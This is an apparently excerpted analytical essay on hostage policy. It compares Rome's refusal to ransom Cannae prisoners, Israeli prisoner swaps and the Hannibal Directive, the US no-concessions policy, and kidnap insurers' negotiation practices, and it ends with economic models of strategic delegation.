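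The senators' motives are even harder to establish. Livy introduces Torquatus's speech as what he "is said to have spoken", so it is better evidence of what later Romans admired than of what persuaded the Senate. Romans certainly invented stories on this theme. In one legend, the Carthaginians sent the captured Roman general Regulus to Rome in 250 BCE to support an exchange of prisoners, but he argued against it. Stern (2023), in *Regulus, Hannibal, and Why Roman POWs Can't Go Home Again*, points out that Regulus had been dead for five years by then, and that Rome did exchange prisoners in 249 BCE.

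### The families and the men who escaped

The prisoners' families still cared about them. In Livy's account, a crowd outside the Senate house wept and begged for the return of their children and brothers, and most of the senators had relatives among the prisoners too. Appian's *Hannibalic War*, a Greek history from the second century CE, says that the relatives offered to pay the ransom with their own money. In Gellius's version, the families begged the delegates to break their oath and stay. The Senate therefore overrode the wishes of the people who cared most about the prisoners.

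About 10,000 other soldiers had escaped from the battle. The people of Venusia, a town near the battlefield, took thousands of them into their homes and gave them clothes, money and weapons. But the Senate later sent the survivors to Sicily and forbade them to set foot in Italy until the war was over. Livy adds that they could not spend the winter in towns. When they begged the general Marcellus for a chance to fight, he asked the Senate for permission to use them. According to Plutarch, the Senate answered that Rome did not need cowards, but that Marcellus could have them as long as he gave them none of the usual awards for bravery.

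Hannibal had no hold over the soldiers who escaped, so resisting his demands gave Rome no direct reason to punish them. Torquatus had even praised them as better soldiers than the prisoners. Their punishment looks as if Rome's harshness towards captives had spread to them. A less damning explanation is that soldiers who knew Rome would not ransom them had more reason to flee before they could be captured, so a Senate that wanted them to stand and fight had to discourage flight as well. Either way, men who had cost Rome no ransom were kept from home for years. The consul Varro, whom many Romans held mainly responsible for the defeat, received official thanks for not despairing of the republic.

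### Ransoms before and after Cannae

Torquatus claimed that refusing to ransom prisoners was an ancestral custom, but Stern argues that until Cannae, Rome had ransomed and exchanged them like everyone else. In his view, the defeat revived memories of older humiliations, including a ransom Rome paid to the Gauls in 387 BCE, and disdain for prisoners then became permanent.

An episode from the year before Cannae complicates this view. Plutarch's *Life of Fabius Maximus* describes a deal between Hannibal and Fabius, then dictator. They would exchange prisoners one for one, and whichever side got back more men would pay 250 drachmas for each extra man. After the exchange, Hannibal still held 240 Romans. The Senate refused to pay for them and criticised Fabius for trying to recover men whose cowardice had led to their capture. Fabius sold his land, paid the ransom himself and would not let the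 men repay him.

The sum was only ten talents, a fortieth of what Polybius's figures imply for Cannae, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the Senate's attitude. Some senators already thought little of soldiers who surrendered. Mark (2021), in *Fabius Maximus and the deployment of ransom in the Second Punic War*, adds that Fabius gained the personal loyalty of the men he freed, and that soldiers' loyalty to individual generals later became dangerous to the Republic. Fear of similar personal loyalties could have made senators reluctant to let rich citizens buy back thousands of soldiers in 216, though Livy does not mention this.

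Romans did not give up ransom for good. *Redemptio Captivorum* (2026), a chapter on Roman prisoners of war, explains that under Roman law a captured citizen became a slave of the enemy and lost his place in the political community, but could recover his freedom and rights if someone redeemed him. At first, his family was responsible for redeeming him. Later, laws regulated ransoms, and emperors and bishops also paid them.

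### The men who came back

Rome recovered some of its prisoners after winning the war. The historian Fronda, in a study of Roman victory parades, writes that the peace treaty negotiated by the general Scipio freed 4,000 Romans held in Africa. One of them, a young senator named Culleo, walked behind Scipio's chariot in the parade wearing the felt cap of a freed slave.

More prisoners returned in 194 BCE, 22 years after Cannae. The general Flamininus had defeated the king of Macedon and was about to leave Greece, where about 1,200 Romans captured during the war with Hannibal were working as slaves. According to Plutarch's *Life of Flamininus*, some of them had met their brothers or sons among the victorious troops. Flamininus was upset by their condition but would not take them from their owners. The Achaeans, a league of Greek cities allied with Rome, then bought them for five minae each and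 gave them to him as a gift. *Second Macedonian War*, a chapter of Theodor Mommsen's nineteenth-century history of Rome, gives a less romantic account, in which Flamininus asked the Greek cities to send him the captives within thirty days as the only return for the freedom Rome had given them.

The Achaeans paid 100 talents in all, two-thirds more per man than the three minae Hannibal had asked for. Even if all 1,200 men had been captured at Cannae, which is unlikely, they would have made up only 15% of the 8,000 prisoners taken there.

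The freed men shaved their heads, put on felt caps and followed Flamininus's chariot through Rome. Plutarch thought they were the most glorious part of the parade. Fronda argues that Flamininus staged the parade to outshine Scipio, who had displayed only one freed Roman, and to help his brother win an election. This makes the parade weak evidence of Flamininus's own feelings but better evidence of the public's, because it would have won few votes from people who no longer cared about the prisoners.

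### Whether Rome cared less

If Rome was conceding less but still cared as much about its captives, it should have helped them whenever it could do so without enriching an enemy or making surrender more attractive. It did so in its treaty with Carthage, using its victory to get its people back. The exile of the survivors is harder to reconcile with Rome caring as much as before, even if its purpose was to deter others from running away.

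The recovery of the prisoners from Greece is the most revealing case, because Rome could have bought the men without undermining its policy. Hannibal would have received none of the money, and 22 years of slavery had given other soldiers little reason to surrender. Yet in both accounts the Greeks had to provide the men. Romans were glad to have them back, but nothing in either account suggests that the state spent its own money to free them.

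The ancient accounts differ, and if Gellius is right that Hannibal offered to exchange prisoners, Rome could have recovered some of its men without giving him silver, so fear of enriching him explains less of the refusal. By contrast, evidence that senators had tried to trace the prisoners between 216 and 194 would suggest that their concern for the men had not weakened.

Most likely, the Senate conceded less and had never cared much about soldiers who surrendered. It had refused to pay for Fabius's 240 men before Cannae, so Hannibal's larger demand did not create that attitude, though it may have hardened it. Torquatus's speech, as Livy wrote it, shows how a refusal to pay can encourage people to care less. Besides arguing for discipline, he argued that the prisoners were no longer worth having. Junius had feared this more than the refusal itself, because he expected people to think the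 Senate had refused because it judged the men worthless, not because it grudged the money.

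## Israel and the United States under repeated hostage-taking

The evidence on Rome comes from a few ancient writers who favored stories with a moral. For Israel and the United States, there are opinion polls, kidnapping databases and official inquiries, so it is easier to see whose attitudes hardened. Militant groups have been seizing citizens of both countries for more than fifty years, and the two governments have responded very differently. Israel has freed thousands of prisoners to get a few people back. The United States declared in 1973 that it would not give in to terrorists, but has since found many ways around that policy.

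### What Israel has paid

In 1985 Israel freed 1,150 prisoners in return for three soldiers. Israelis call this the Jibril deal, after the Palestinian commander whose group held the soldiers. In 2011 Israel freed 1,027 prisoners for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, whom Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, had held for five years. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 250. Three more exchanges followed, for which the prisoner totals are rounded press counts.

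| Exchange | Hostages returned | Prisoners freed | Prisoners per hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3 | 1,150 | 383 |
| 2011 | 1 | 1,027 | 1,027 |
| November 2023 | 81 Israelis | 240 | 3 |
| January–February 2025 | 33, of whom 8 were dead | 1,700 to 2,000 | 50 to 60 |
| October 2025 | 20 alive, and the remains of others | nearly 2,000 | about 100 per living hostage |

Israel could have valued its people just as much after 2011 and still freed fewer prisoners per hostage, because Hamas had far more hostages to trade and wanted a halt to the fighting as well as prisoners. Many of the people Israel freed in 2025 were Gazans whom the army had detained during the war.

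Israelis could see how the prisoner exchanges had harmed them. Yahya Sinwar, whom Israel released in the 2011 exchange, later led Hamas in Gaza and planned the attack of 7 October 2023.

Jewish law makes redeeming captives a religious duty, which the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides ranked above feeding the poor. But the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, forbids paying more for captives than they are worth, for the sake of good order in the world. The Talmud, which comments on the Mishnah, suggests two reasons: high ransoms might ruin the community, or they might encourage kidnappers to take more people. A rich man may spend as much of his own money as he likes if the first reason is the right one, but not if the second is. The Talmud mentions a man who paid 13,000 gold dinars for his daughter, and a rabbi who doubted that the sages had approved.

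The Mishnah's rule clearly limits concessions without reducing concern for captives, since the duty to redeem them still applies below the limit. Later rabbis argued about exceptions, such as captives whose lives were in danger. A German king imprisoned Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg in 1286, and Meir died in captivity seven years later. According to tradition, he had forbidden his followers to pay an exorbitant ransom for him.

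### A limit that no government adopted

Israel tried to write a modern version of the rule. In July 2008 the defence minister, Ehud Barak, set up a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, to work out principles for future negotiations. It reported in January 2012, three months after Shalit came home. According to Ynet, Barak said the time had come to stop the "slippery slope" that began with the Jibril deal. The Jerusalem Post's *Panel recommends end to mass prisoner swaps* reports that the committee advised against further large exchanges like the one for Shalit. The detailed proposals are secret, but Ynet's *New coordinator supports, while PM delays Shamgar report on captives* says they allow only a handful of prisoners in exchange for captives, and only remains in exchange for remains.

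No government put these limits into effect. When campaigners went to court in 2018 to have the findings published, the chief military censor argued that publication could harm Israel's security, according to Harel (2018), in *IDF warns*. Limits that kidnappers have never seen cannot deter them, and a government can quietly exceed them, though secrecy may help a negotiator hide how far he can go.

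Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later told his cabinet that ministers had received the recommendations before October 2023 but had made no operational decisions, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu urges new limits on prisoner release*. He also argued that hostage deals would encourage kidnappings. But The Jerusalem Post reports that after the last hostages had come home, a party in his coalition proposed a law to limit exchanges, and he told his own party to oppose it. Successive Israeli leaders have wanted limits on future exchanges but have not wanted to be bound by them once a kidnapping happens.

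### Public opinion and the government's war aims

Forty years of exchanges do not seem to have made the Israeli public care less about captives. A newspaper poll in October 2011 found 79% in favour of the deal for Shalit. During the war in Gaza, pollsters asked Israelis to choose between toppling Hamas and bringing the hostages home. *How anger and contempt affect hostage recovery policy* (Petersen, 2026) reports that in January 2024, 47% of Israeli Jews chose the hostages and 42% chose toppling Hamas. By September the split was 59% to 32%, and by the summer of 2025 the lead for bringing the hostages home was overwhelming.

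Few Israelis are likely to have known a hostage personally. Yet in each of the four rounds of a survey described in *Forming and changing opinions about hostage negotiations during war*, between 35% and 40% of respondents chose the highest possible score for how connected they felt to the hostages' families. People who felt more connected were more likely to support a deal, whatever their politics.

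The government's priorities were different. Petersen points out that the deal Israel accepted in January 2025 had been available in much the same form for at least eight months, while hostages were dying. When Israel went back to war that spring, the army's orders listed securing the hostages' release last among six goals. Netanyahu called their rescue a "very important goal" but said victory was the supreme one. The army's chief warned that Israel might lose the hostages altogether in the offensive. Petersen, like many observers, credits the exchanges of 2025 largely to pressure from President Trump.

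Petersen attributes the government's choices to contempt for the enemy and to anger, which makes people want to punish and take risks. Under this explanation, an owner may value a hostage as much as ever but act as though the hostage mattered less, because the wish to punish has grown stronger. Robert Frank saw anger as a protection for people who have something to lose, but in Gaza it may have worked against those already in captivity. Netanyahu also had political reasons to continue the war, since his coalition depended on ministers who opposed ending it, and he could argue that destroying Hamas would prevent later kidnappings. The government's order of priorities is well documented, but Petersen inferred the emotions behind it.

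The clearest indifference in the polls was towards Palestinian civilians. Between October 2023 and March 2024, over 80% of respondents thought that their suffering should play little or no part in Israeli policy. Petersen traces such attitudes to long before the war, so the hostage-taking cannot have created them on its own.

### The Hannibal directive

The Israeli army has also tried to stop captors from getting away with a hostage. Three officers of its Northern Command drew up an order for this, known as the Hannibal Directive, in 1986, after Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia militia, tried to drag two soldiers into southern Lebanon, according to *'Unlawful, unethical, horrifying'* (Fink, 2024). The army never published the full text, and censors kept the subject out of the press until 2003. One line that became public required soldiers to stop a kidnapping by all means, "even at the price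 of striking and harming our own forces". Israel Hayom gives the example of shooting at a car in which kidnappers are driving a soldier away.

Israelis disagree about how far the order let soldiers endanger a captured comrade. Yaakov Amidror, who helped draft it, has said that it let them risk his life but not kill him, according to The Jerusalem Post. Asa Kasher, an expert on military ethics, agreed and complained that commanders had misunderstood the order for decades, according to *Israel revokes policy on preventing capture of soldiers at all costs*. *New IDF orders to thwart soldier abductions replace misunderstood protocol* (Gross, 2017) explains that some officers believed they should deliberately kill a soldier to prevent his capture. Israel's state comptroller, who audits the government, later found that the order was unclear about "the value of an abducted soldier's life" and that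 different units had different versions, according to Israel Hayom's *Comptroller* (2018). The danger a captured soldier faced from his own side therefore depended partly on who commanded the troops nearby.

The logic of the directive depends on Israel still caring about its soldiers, so the order does not show that Israel had come to care less. A state that did not care could let the kidnappers leave and ignore their demands. Because Israel expected to concede almost anything to free captives, its army had reason to stop the kidnappers by almost any means and became more willing to endanger the soldiers they had taken. Israel Hayom says the order gained support after the Jibril deal, which fits this explanation.

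That concern could also harm other people. On 1 August 2014 the army believed that Hamas had captured Lieutenant Hadar Goldin in Rafah, in southern Gaza. Tanks charged into inhabited neighbourhoods, and artillery and aircraft reportedly fired on every vehicle leaving the area. Gross cites Palestinian reports of about 120 deaths and an army figure of about 40. Amnesty International counted at least 135 civilians killed, including 75 children. The army later concluded that Goldin had died in the fighting.

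The chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, cancelled the directive in June 2016, and three new orders replaced it the following January, instructing soldiers to fire at abductors "while avoiding hitting the captive". According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to reform controversial anti-kidnapping Hannibal Protocol*, the army would no longer shoot directly at a vehicle carrying a captive soldier but would still fire on the roads it might use to escape. The reform therefore protected captured soldiers more than people living along those roads.

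### What investigators found about 7 October

The Israeli army seems to have used the Hannibal Directive even after cancelling it. Haaretz's *IDF Ordered Hannibal Directive on October 7* uses documents and testimony to describe the order's use at three army facilities that Hamas had entered, and reports that it may have endangered civilians as well as soldiers. The newspaper could not establish how many people Israeli fire hit as a result.

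The UN Commission of Inquiry (2024) concluded that Israeli forces had probably applied the directive in at least two other cases, killing up to 14 Israeli civilians. In one, a helicopter killed a woman whom militants were taking to Gaza. In the other, tank fire at a house in the village of Be'eri killed some or all of 13 hostages inside. The army's own inquiry into Be'eri concluded instead that the captors had probably killed most of them. Kasher, who helped write the army's code of ethics, called the alleged use of the directive against civilians unlawful and horrifying.

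If the commission is right, the army used a measure meant for captured soldiers on civilians, whom it exists to protect. It was responding to abductions, so this does not show that it neglected civilians when nobody was taking hostages. But a harsh doctrine may be hard to undo. Eisenkot withdrew the text, yet officers who had trained with it for years may have fallen back on it in the chaos of the first hours.

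### How the United States came to refuse

Americans have paid ransoms for most of their history. According to War on the Rocks, Congress sent $1 million in the 1790s to free ships and crews captured by North African pirates, who took another 700 Americans over the next 20 years. Churches in Atlantic ports collected "redemption money" for captive sailors.

Jenkins (2018) explains in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research institute RAND, that the modern U.S. policy of refusing concessions began as a way to make other governments do the bargaining. When Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, Brazil freed 15 prisoners to get him back. The United States approved because it held that a host country must do whatever was necessary to protect diplomats.

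In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Among other things, it demanded the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about the demand, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and murdered both Americans and a Belgian official a few hours later. His answer about this one demand became general policy, which officials later defended mainly as a deterrent.

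US policy strictly forbids only ransoms that the government itself pays to groups on its list of foreign terrorist organisations, which are involved in a small fraction of kidnappings, according to *Who supports hostage recovery?* (Gilbert and Prather, 2026). Families and companies often pay, and the FBI often helps them when the kidnapping happens inside the United States. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing Americans held in Lebanon. Some hostages came home, but kidnappers took others to replace them.

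### The families of American hostages

Between 2012 and 2014, the Islamic State (ISIS) held four Americans in Syria. It beheaded three, beginning with the journalist James Foley, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity. Foley's mother, Diane, told a meeting covered by PBS that officials had repeatedly assured her that "this policy keeps us safe". She began to doubt that assurance after her son's murder. According to Jenkins, officials warned at least two families that prosecutors might charge them if they tried to pay a ransom, although the Justice Department said it had never considered charging them. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the Washington research institute New America, notes that some families said the government's poor coordination had added to their distress and might have contributed to the deaths.

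Families also had to decide how much love to show in public. PBS describes them wondering whether to go to the media, because the attention might make the hostage more valuable to the captors.

President Obama ordered a review in 2014 and issued a new directive in June 2015. It created a Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell to coordinate agencies, a special envoy to handle diplomacy and a coordinator to work with families. The government still banned itself from paying ransoms, but officials could now talk to hostage-takers directly and help families do so. Obama also confirmed that the government would not prosecute relatives for paying ransoms. Jenkins points out that it had never prosecuted anyone for this, although some newspapers reported the statement as a change.

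The treatment of families before 2015 is the best American evidence that a refusal to concede can affect other decisions. Telling a mother what the government knows about her son gives his kidnappers nothing, so a policy aimed only at kidnappers gave officials no reason to withhold it. But secrecy rules and rivalry between agencies might explain the officials' coldness just as well. In either case, the reform showed that a government could treat families better while still refusing to pay. Diane Foley set up the James W. Foley Legacy Foundation to monitor that treatment, and its *Bringing Americans Home 2019* (2019) was the first review of hostage families' experiences from outside the government.

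### What refusal does to the captives

In March 2013 gunmen in Syria seized two aid workers who were travelling together, the Briton David Haines and the Italian Federico Motka, and held them in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014, and four months later ISIS beheaded Haines. *Held Hostage*, a 2015 study by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, opens with their case. Britain, like the United States, refuses to pay ransoms, while news reports have often named Italy among the countries that pay.

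Larger datasets show the same pattern. New America used public sources to compile a list of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. Of the hostages held by jihadists, 81% of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Americans made up about a fifth of all the hostages on the list but almost half of the 90 whom captors murdered. The West Point study found that jihadists killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

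Some of the difference must come from hatred of the United States, which was fighting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. ISIS also killed hostages to attract recruits and frighten its enemies, and a ransom might not have stopped it. But the West Point researchers note that jihadists disliked France for similar reasons and still released far more of its citizens. Haines and Motka had the same captors and prison, but we can't tell from one pair of men how much of the difference was due to money.

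France tried to toughen its policy in 2010. New America found that 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages on its list came after that change. However, at least five of the 12 resulted from rescue attempts or reprisals for real or threatened raids, so they show the danger of trying to free hostages by force, not of refusing to pay. France also did not stop paying altogether.

### Whether paying leads to more kidnappings

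A government might accept worse outcomes for today's hostages if refusing to pay meant fewer hostages tomorrow. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this with a statistical model that detects when the rate of kidnappings jumped. They compared the United States and Britain with two overlapping groups: the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' past successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

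New America found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took. The most hostages came from the United States (225), followed by Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137). These are counts rather than rates, which weakens the conclusion. If three times as many Americans as French people worked in dangerous places, an American there was about half as likely as a French person to be taken hostage.

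The two findings may also be compatible. Jihadists often seize any foreigner they can, or buy one from a criminal gang, and decide later what to do with the captive. A ransom from one European government might therefore lead them to kidnap more foreigners of every nationality, without making the payer's own citizens more likely targets than others. Citizens of countries that refuse to pay would also be kidnapped more often, and they would be the least likely to come home.

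Jenkins reviewed these studies together with RAND's own research, which began in the 1970s. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, with no clear drop after 1973. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnappers is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters them, but admits that neither is solid. After Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, guerrillas took more diplomats and obtained the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused such demands. Catching the kidnappers and breaking up their groups seemed to reduce kidnappings most.

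Suppose jihadists seize 100 Americans and 75 do not go free, as in New America's figures. If the United States began paying ransoms, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues implies 187 kidnappings. At the European rate, about 36 of those captives would not go free, fewer than half the original 75. This rough calculation assumes that policy explains the whole difference between American and European outcomes. If policy explains less than about 60% of it, paying would leave more Americans in captivity or dead than refusing would.

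The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists kill using ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, a 2025 study of West Africa by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga found that ransoms led to more terrorism in some cases. But three case studies in *Paying terrorist ransoms* showed no consistent relationship between payments and attacks. Refusing to pay may still save lives overall, but it harms the hostages and their families, and nobody can identify the people it saves.

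### What never reaches the databases

Information about whether governments paid ransoms comes mainly from the same governments that deny paying them. For 2001 to 2013, Brandt and colleagues recorded concessions in only about 24% of cases involving the countries with a reputation for making them, compared with about 11% for the United States and Britain. Many payments must be missing from these figures. *Paying terrorist ransoms*, which covers 20 countries, found large differences between what governments said in public and what they did in private.

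Secrecy also affects which kidnappings are reported. If a company quietly pays and its employee is home within a week, newspapers may never hear of it, while a beheading makes news everywhere. A list drawn from public sources will therefore miss many hostages who survived, especially those from countries where somebody usually pays. This may make captivity look more dangerous than it is, and may hide a tendency for kidnappers to prefer those countries' citizens. Insurers and private negotiators know more about such cases but rarely publish it.

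Governments also withhold details of their successes. New America reports that the Fusion Cell claimed to have overseen the release of about 100 hostages in its first year and a half, a quarter of them from terrorist groups, but gave no details. Without knowing who held these people or what anyone paid, researchers cannot tell whether the 2015 reform improved a hostage's chances. Cases with unknown outcomes also affect the results. In New America's figures, 43% of American hostages had died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, but this falls to 28% when the unknown cases are left out.

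### Who hardened

The American public shows no more sign of indifference than the Israeli public. A month after Foley's murder, 94% of Americans had heard of it, a higher share than for any other news event the pollsters had asked about in five years. Gilbert and Prather surveyed 1,895 Americans in 2020 and 2,677 in January 2025 about a hypothetical American hostage. Broad majorities in both parties wanted the government to try to recover the hostage. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to pay a ransom, and people in both parties generally liked a proposal less when it came from the other party's president. These disagreements were about what to concede and who should get the credit. However, there are no comparable surveys from before 1973, so these cannot rule out a slow decline in concern.

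American governments have also kept risking lives to rescue hostages they would not pay ransom for. Between 2001 and 2015, special forces tried to rescue 33 Americans, according to figures Petersen cites. They recovered four, and five died during the missions. A government that had stopped caring about its hostages would not have sent soldiers after them, although rescues also serve to punish kidnappers. The United States bargains openly when the captors are governments, which by 2023 held most of the Americans in captivity abroad. That year it recovered five people from Iran through a prisoner exchange and an agreement to unfreeze $6 billion in Iranian oil revenue, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Foreign governments hold more American hostages than terrorist groups* (2023) reports.

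The harshest measures in the two countries were an order that the Israeli army wrote in secret and warnings that American officials gave hostages' families in private. Both governments softened these measures after people outside learned about them and objected. In the United States, the objections came largely from the families, who had never stopped wanting their relatives back. Repeated extortion had hardened some of the decision-makers, but enough other people still cared about the hostages to make them change the policies.

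Israel's behaviour towards Goldin was just as mixed. In 2014 the army bombarded Rafah to stop his captors from taking him away, at the risk of killing him if he was still alive. His family then campaigned for the return of his remains, although he could no longer fight, vote or give away secrets. Hamas handed them over in November 2025, eleven years after his death, and his parents buried him.

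## Kidnap insurers: handing the bargaining to professionals

Israeli and American officials had to bargain over hostages while voters and families watched, but companies and wealthy families usually bargain in private. Many now have professional help, which few had in the early 1970s, when left-wing guerrillas in Argentina found that firms would pay huge sums for a kidnapped executive. According to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*, these kidnappings culminated in a $60 million ransom for Jorge Born (about $275 million in 2018 money), which remains the largest known ransom of modern times.

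Insurance against kidnapping has since become common, and about three-quarters of the Fortune 500 buy it for some of their staff. *Kidnap and ransom insurance*, an article on its use in international business, describes a package that combines reimbursement with security advice, help in negotiations and psychological support. Such a package might let owners rely on a more detached negotiator while caring about the hostage as much as ever.

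### Who does what

Much of what outsiders know about this business comes from Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London who studied the insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where competing groups called syndicates sell insurance. *Held to ransom* (Shortland, 2019) explains that these insurers make money only if kidnappings are rare and end quickly, cheaply and without violence. They therefore begin with prevention, putting customers in touch with security consultants who know which hotels, roads and taxi firms are safe.

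If kidnappers take someone anyway, the insurer provides a consultant from a crisis-response firm it keeps on retainer. The consultant gives advice, but a relative of the hostage almost always does the talking. The family or employer raises the ransom, and the insurer reimburses them afterwards.

The hostage usually knows nothing about the policy, because employers must keep it secret from their staff. Confirming that it exists usually voids it. Captors could otherwise force the information out of a hostage and raise their demand. Consultants also prefer the family or a struggling subsidiary to front the negotiation, so that the kidnappers think they are dealing with someone who has little money.

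### Offers that rise by less each time

Kidnappers want to find out the most a family can pay, so they start with a demand far above what they expect. In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, Shortland warns that a family that immediately offers a million dollars will convince them they can get much more. If the kidnappers accept a first offer, they are probably calling from the back of a car and desperate to get rid of the hostage.

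Suppose the usual ransom in the area is $10,000. Circuit Magazine's *Understanding Ransom Demands*, a guide from the security trade, recommends asking for proof that the hostage is alive and making no offer until the kidnappers lower their demand. The family then offers about two-thirds of the usual ransom, perhaps $6,650. Later offers might be $8,420, $9,310 and $9,740. Each increase is about half the one before, so the family seems to be running out of money. The guide also recommends odd amounts, presumably because they look like what a family has scraped together. The kidnappers release the hostage when they expect the next increase to be too small to justify holding on.

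The hardest rule for relatives to follow is never to offer more in response to a threat. If a threat brings in money once, the kidnappers will repeat it, with more violence, until it stops working. The consultant must persuade relatives to change the subject while someone they love is begging for their life. Carlos Seoane, a Mexican consultant, told The Economist that his hands shook when he first listened to a negotiation as a trainee, but that after another 116 kidnappings he was "made of ice".

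All this is conceding less, since the consultant works only on what the kidnappers believe they can get.

### Why insurers police one another

Consultants charge by the day, and every extra day is agony for the family, so paying a little more to finish early is tempting. Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), also by Shortland, points out that most of the cost of an excessive ransom falls on future victims and their insurers. For example, Somali pirates hijacked a few ships a year for decades and released the crews for low six-figure sums. When nervous negotiators offered millions for faster releases, piracy boomed. The average ransom doubled between 2009 and 2011, and stopping the boom took an expensive military intervention.

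Insurers cannot rely on a contract that forbids overpaying, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a consultant had failed to bargain hard enough. Lloyd's can enforce discipline instead, since all kidnap insurance passes through it at some stage. Its 20 or so kidnap syndicates compete for customers but share confidential information about past cases, which they need to set their prices. Lloyd's can exclude a syndicate whose consultants pay too much, and the syndicate then loses access to that information. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) compares this arrangement to a club that does some of the work of a government.

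Unlike a single family, insurers expect hundreds more cases. This gives them another reason to refuse a demand, because a reputation for generosity would cost them money in later cases.

### How many hostages survive, and at what price

By Shortland's figures, 97% to 98% of insured hostages come home when their captors are criminals who want money. The Economist reports her estimate that a hostage's risk of dying during negotiations is 2% with insurance and 9% without it. CIR Magazine's *Kidnap* (2020), a review of her book, gives a survival rate of about 90% for all hostages whose captors demanded a concession.

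The gap between 2% and 9% may overstate how many lives insurance saves, because insured people tend to work for companies that can afford good security and medical care, while many of the uninsured have poor families who bargain alone. Kidnappers rarely know who is insured, so they are not treating insured hostages better on purpose. The difference must come from how the negotiations go or from who the hostages are, and the figures don't show how much each contributes. The figures also come from one researcher, and outsiders cannot check them because insurers share case records only among themselves.

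The number of cases is also small. The consultancy Control Risks works exclusively for customers of Hiscox, an insurer that underwrites more than half of all kidnap insurance by premium. Control Risks' *The Global Advisor* (2026) lists 54 cases that the firm handled in the last quarter of 2025, of which only 19%, or about ten, were kidnappings. At that rate, with a 2% risk of death, the firm would expect to lose fewer than one hostage a year, so a difference between 97% and 98% means very little.

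Most kidnappings are short, and there is no obvious sign that insurance makes them shorter. Control Risks found that 81% of kidnappings in 2016 lasted less than a week and 4% lasted more than four weeks. In late 2025, 85% ended in less than eight days, ranging from 75% in sub-Saharan Africa to 91% in Asia and the Pacific. The recent figures come from public reports, and 97% of the victims were locals, few of whom are likely to have been insured. Shortland says that the vast majority of insured cases also end within a week.

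Ransoms are mostly in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for about $10,000. The claim that good negotiators get the price down to a tenth of the first demand is less informative than the amounts paid, because kidnappers choose the first demand. If they open with $1 million instead of $100,000 and still settle for $10,000, the discount rises from 90% to 99% although the ransom is the same.

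### How an agent can get a better deal than the owner

Kidnap insurance is a practical case of what economists call strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent whose aims differ from one's own because of how the other side will react. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of a car accident. A private driver's threat to sue may not be credible, because suing costs more than it would bring in. An insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases, so it gets a better settlement. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling added that a business can use a debt-collection agency so that debtors can't reach the business to plead or make threats.

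The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd worked out a mathematical version in 1987, using two competing firms. It has four steps:

1. Each owner publicly decides how far to reward a manager for profit and how far for sales.
2. The managers see both contracts and choose how much to produce.
3. A manager with a reward for sales produces more than a manager who thinks only about profit.
4. The rival manager expects this to push down the price, and so produces less.

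Suppose a unit costs 20 to make and sells for 80 minus the two firms' total output. If both managers care only about profit, each makes 20 units and each firm earns 400. If one owner rewards sales so generously that the manager acts as if a unit cost only 5, that manager makes 30 units and the rival cuts back to 15. The first firm's profit rises to 450, even though its manager is not trying to maximise profit, and the rival's falls to 225.

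This works only if the rival knows about the contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a secret contract gives no such advantage in the basic case, where the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and an ordinary contract can get the agent to do the job properly. Secret contracts can matter when those conditions don't hold.

The owner must also be unable to overrule the agent quietly. Schelling noticed this problem with the house buyer's $5,000 bet. The seller could find the other party to the bet and offer them a small sum to cancel it, and the bargaining would start again. *Commitments with Third Parties* proves more generally that if owner, agent and opponent can all keep talking, the owner does no better with an agent than alone. To benefit from an agent, the owner has to cut off contact with the agent or keep the agent away from the opponent.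 Bester and Sákovics reached a milder conclusion in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*. If changing the agent's instructions takes time, the owner keeps some of the advantage of using an agent, because the delay causes losses.

Kidnap insurance meets both conditions poorly. The kidnappers do not know that a consultant is involved, and a desperate father could call them and promise more. But they can observe the pattern of offers and the ransoms that other gangs in the area have received. Insurance therefore probably works less by binding any one family than by keeping local ransoms low, so that kidnappers expect little from the start.

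### A delegate for threats and a delegate for everything

In the opening example, the owner cared only a quarter as much about a hostage worth 100. This made a threat unprofitable if it cost the extortionist 25, but it also led the owner to turn down flood defences for the hostage that cost 40.

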